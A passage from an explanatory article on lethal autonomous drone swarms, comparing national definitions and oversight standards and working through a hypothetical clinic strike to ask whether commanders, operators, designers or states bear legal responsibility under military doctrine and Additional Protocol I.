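China has supported a ban but defined the banned weapons narrowly. Its 2018 paper listed several defining features, including that nobody could terminate the weapon once it was active. A swarm with a stop command might fall outside that definition, even if jamming kept the command from arriving.

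Standards also differ among allies. According to The Cove, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care and for clear human responsibility. A British and an American officer could both approve the three-drone mission but disagree about whether the swap needed a person's attention.

### Who is responsible for an adapted action?

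Suppose the swarm follows one of the scattered tanks into a village and kills people at a clinic next to the tank. The commander had approved an attack on a formation in open country, the operator had lost contact ten minutes before the strike, and the software determined when to fire.

The Pentagon's general position is that people are responsible for such outcomes. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said that operators and their superiors, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. U.S. Army doctrine similarly holds commanders responsible for what their soldiers do. Making commanders answer for whatever the drones do also gives them a reason to set tight limits, insist on good tests and refuse to launch when the information is old.

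But a commander can be answerable within an army without being guilty of a crime. Just Security questions whether, or how, command responsibility would apply to the commander who approved the original targets. This doctrine of international criminal law makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A drone cannot commit a crime, so the commander had no subordinate's crime to prevent. Many war crimes also require intent or knowledge, and this commander neither intended to hit the clinic nor knew it was there.

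Prosecutors could instead look at the commander's own decision to launch. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the treaty requires. Launching a swarm near a village with 20-minute-old target data and no time limit might breach that rule. The case would be much weaker if the commander had set a reasonable time limit and a software fault had caused the drones to ignore it.

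The operator is the easiest person to blame because they released the plan, but they often had the least power to change the result. This operator could not see the village or send an order during the last ten minutes. Blame would be fairer if the operator had received a notice they could understand in time to stop the attack. An operator who had seconds to veto one of 30 alerts had much less control than the word "approved" in a log would suggest.

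Designers, testers and the officials who approved the weapon also made choices that led to what happened at the clinic, such as how long the drones should keep searching and what counted as the same tank. They may have known better than the commander how often the software made mistakes. But they could not foresee a particular village, and a commander can misuse a sound weapon. The 2026 memorandum strengthens that defence for companies, because it directs agencies to ensure that no vendor can disable a system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that cannot stop the weapon is harder to blame for a decision to keep using it, though it could still be held responsible for a defect it had hidden.

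Under Additional Protocol I, a state that is party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may owe compensation for violations, whichever individual was at fault. This gives victims a claim that does not depend on proving what one officer knew. It does much less to discourage careless launches, because the officer who made the decision doesn't pay the compensation.

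Sharing responsibility among these people is reasonable, but it can leave everyone with a partial excuse. The records in the Senate's draft would help by showing which data the weapon used to choose the tank. Investigators would also need the approved limits, the time of the last contact, and a record of each change the drones made afterward. Without those details, they could not tell whether the commander had set no time limit or a drone had exceeded it.
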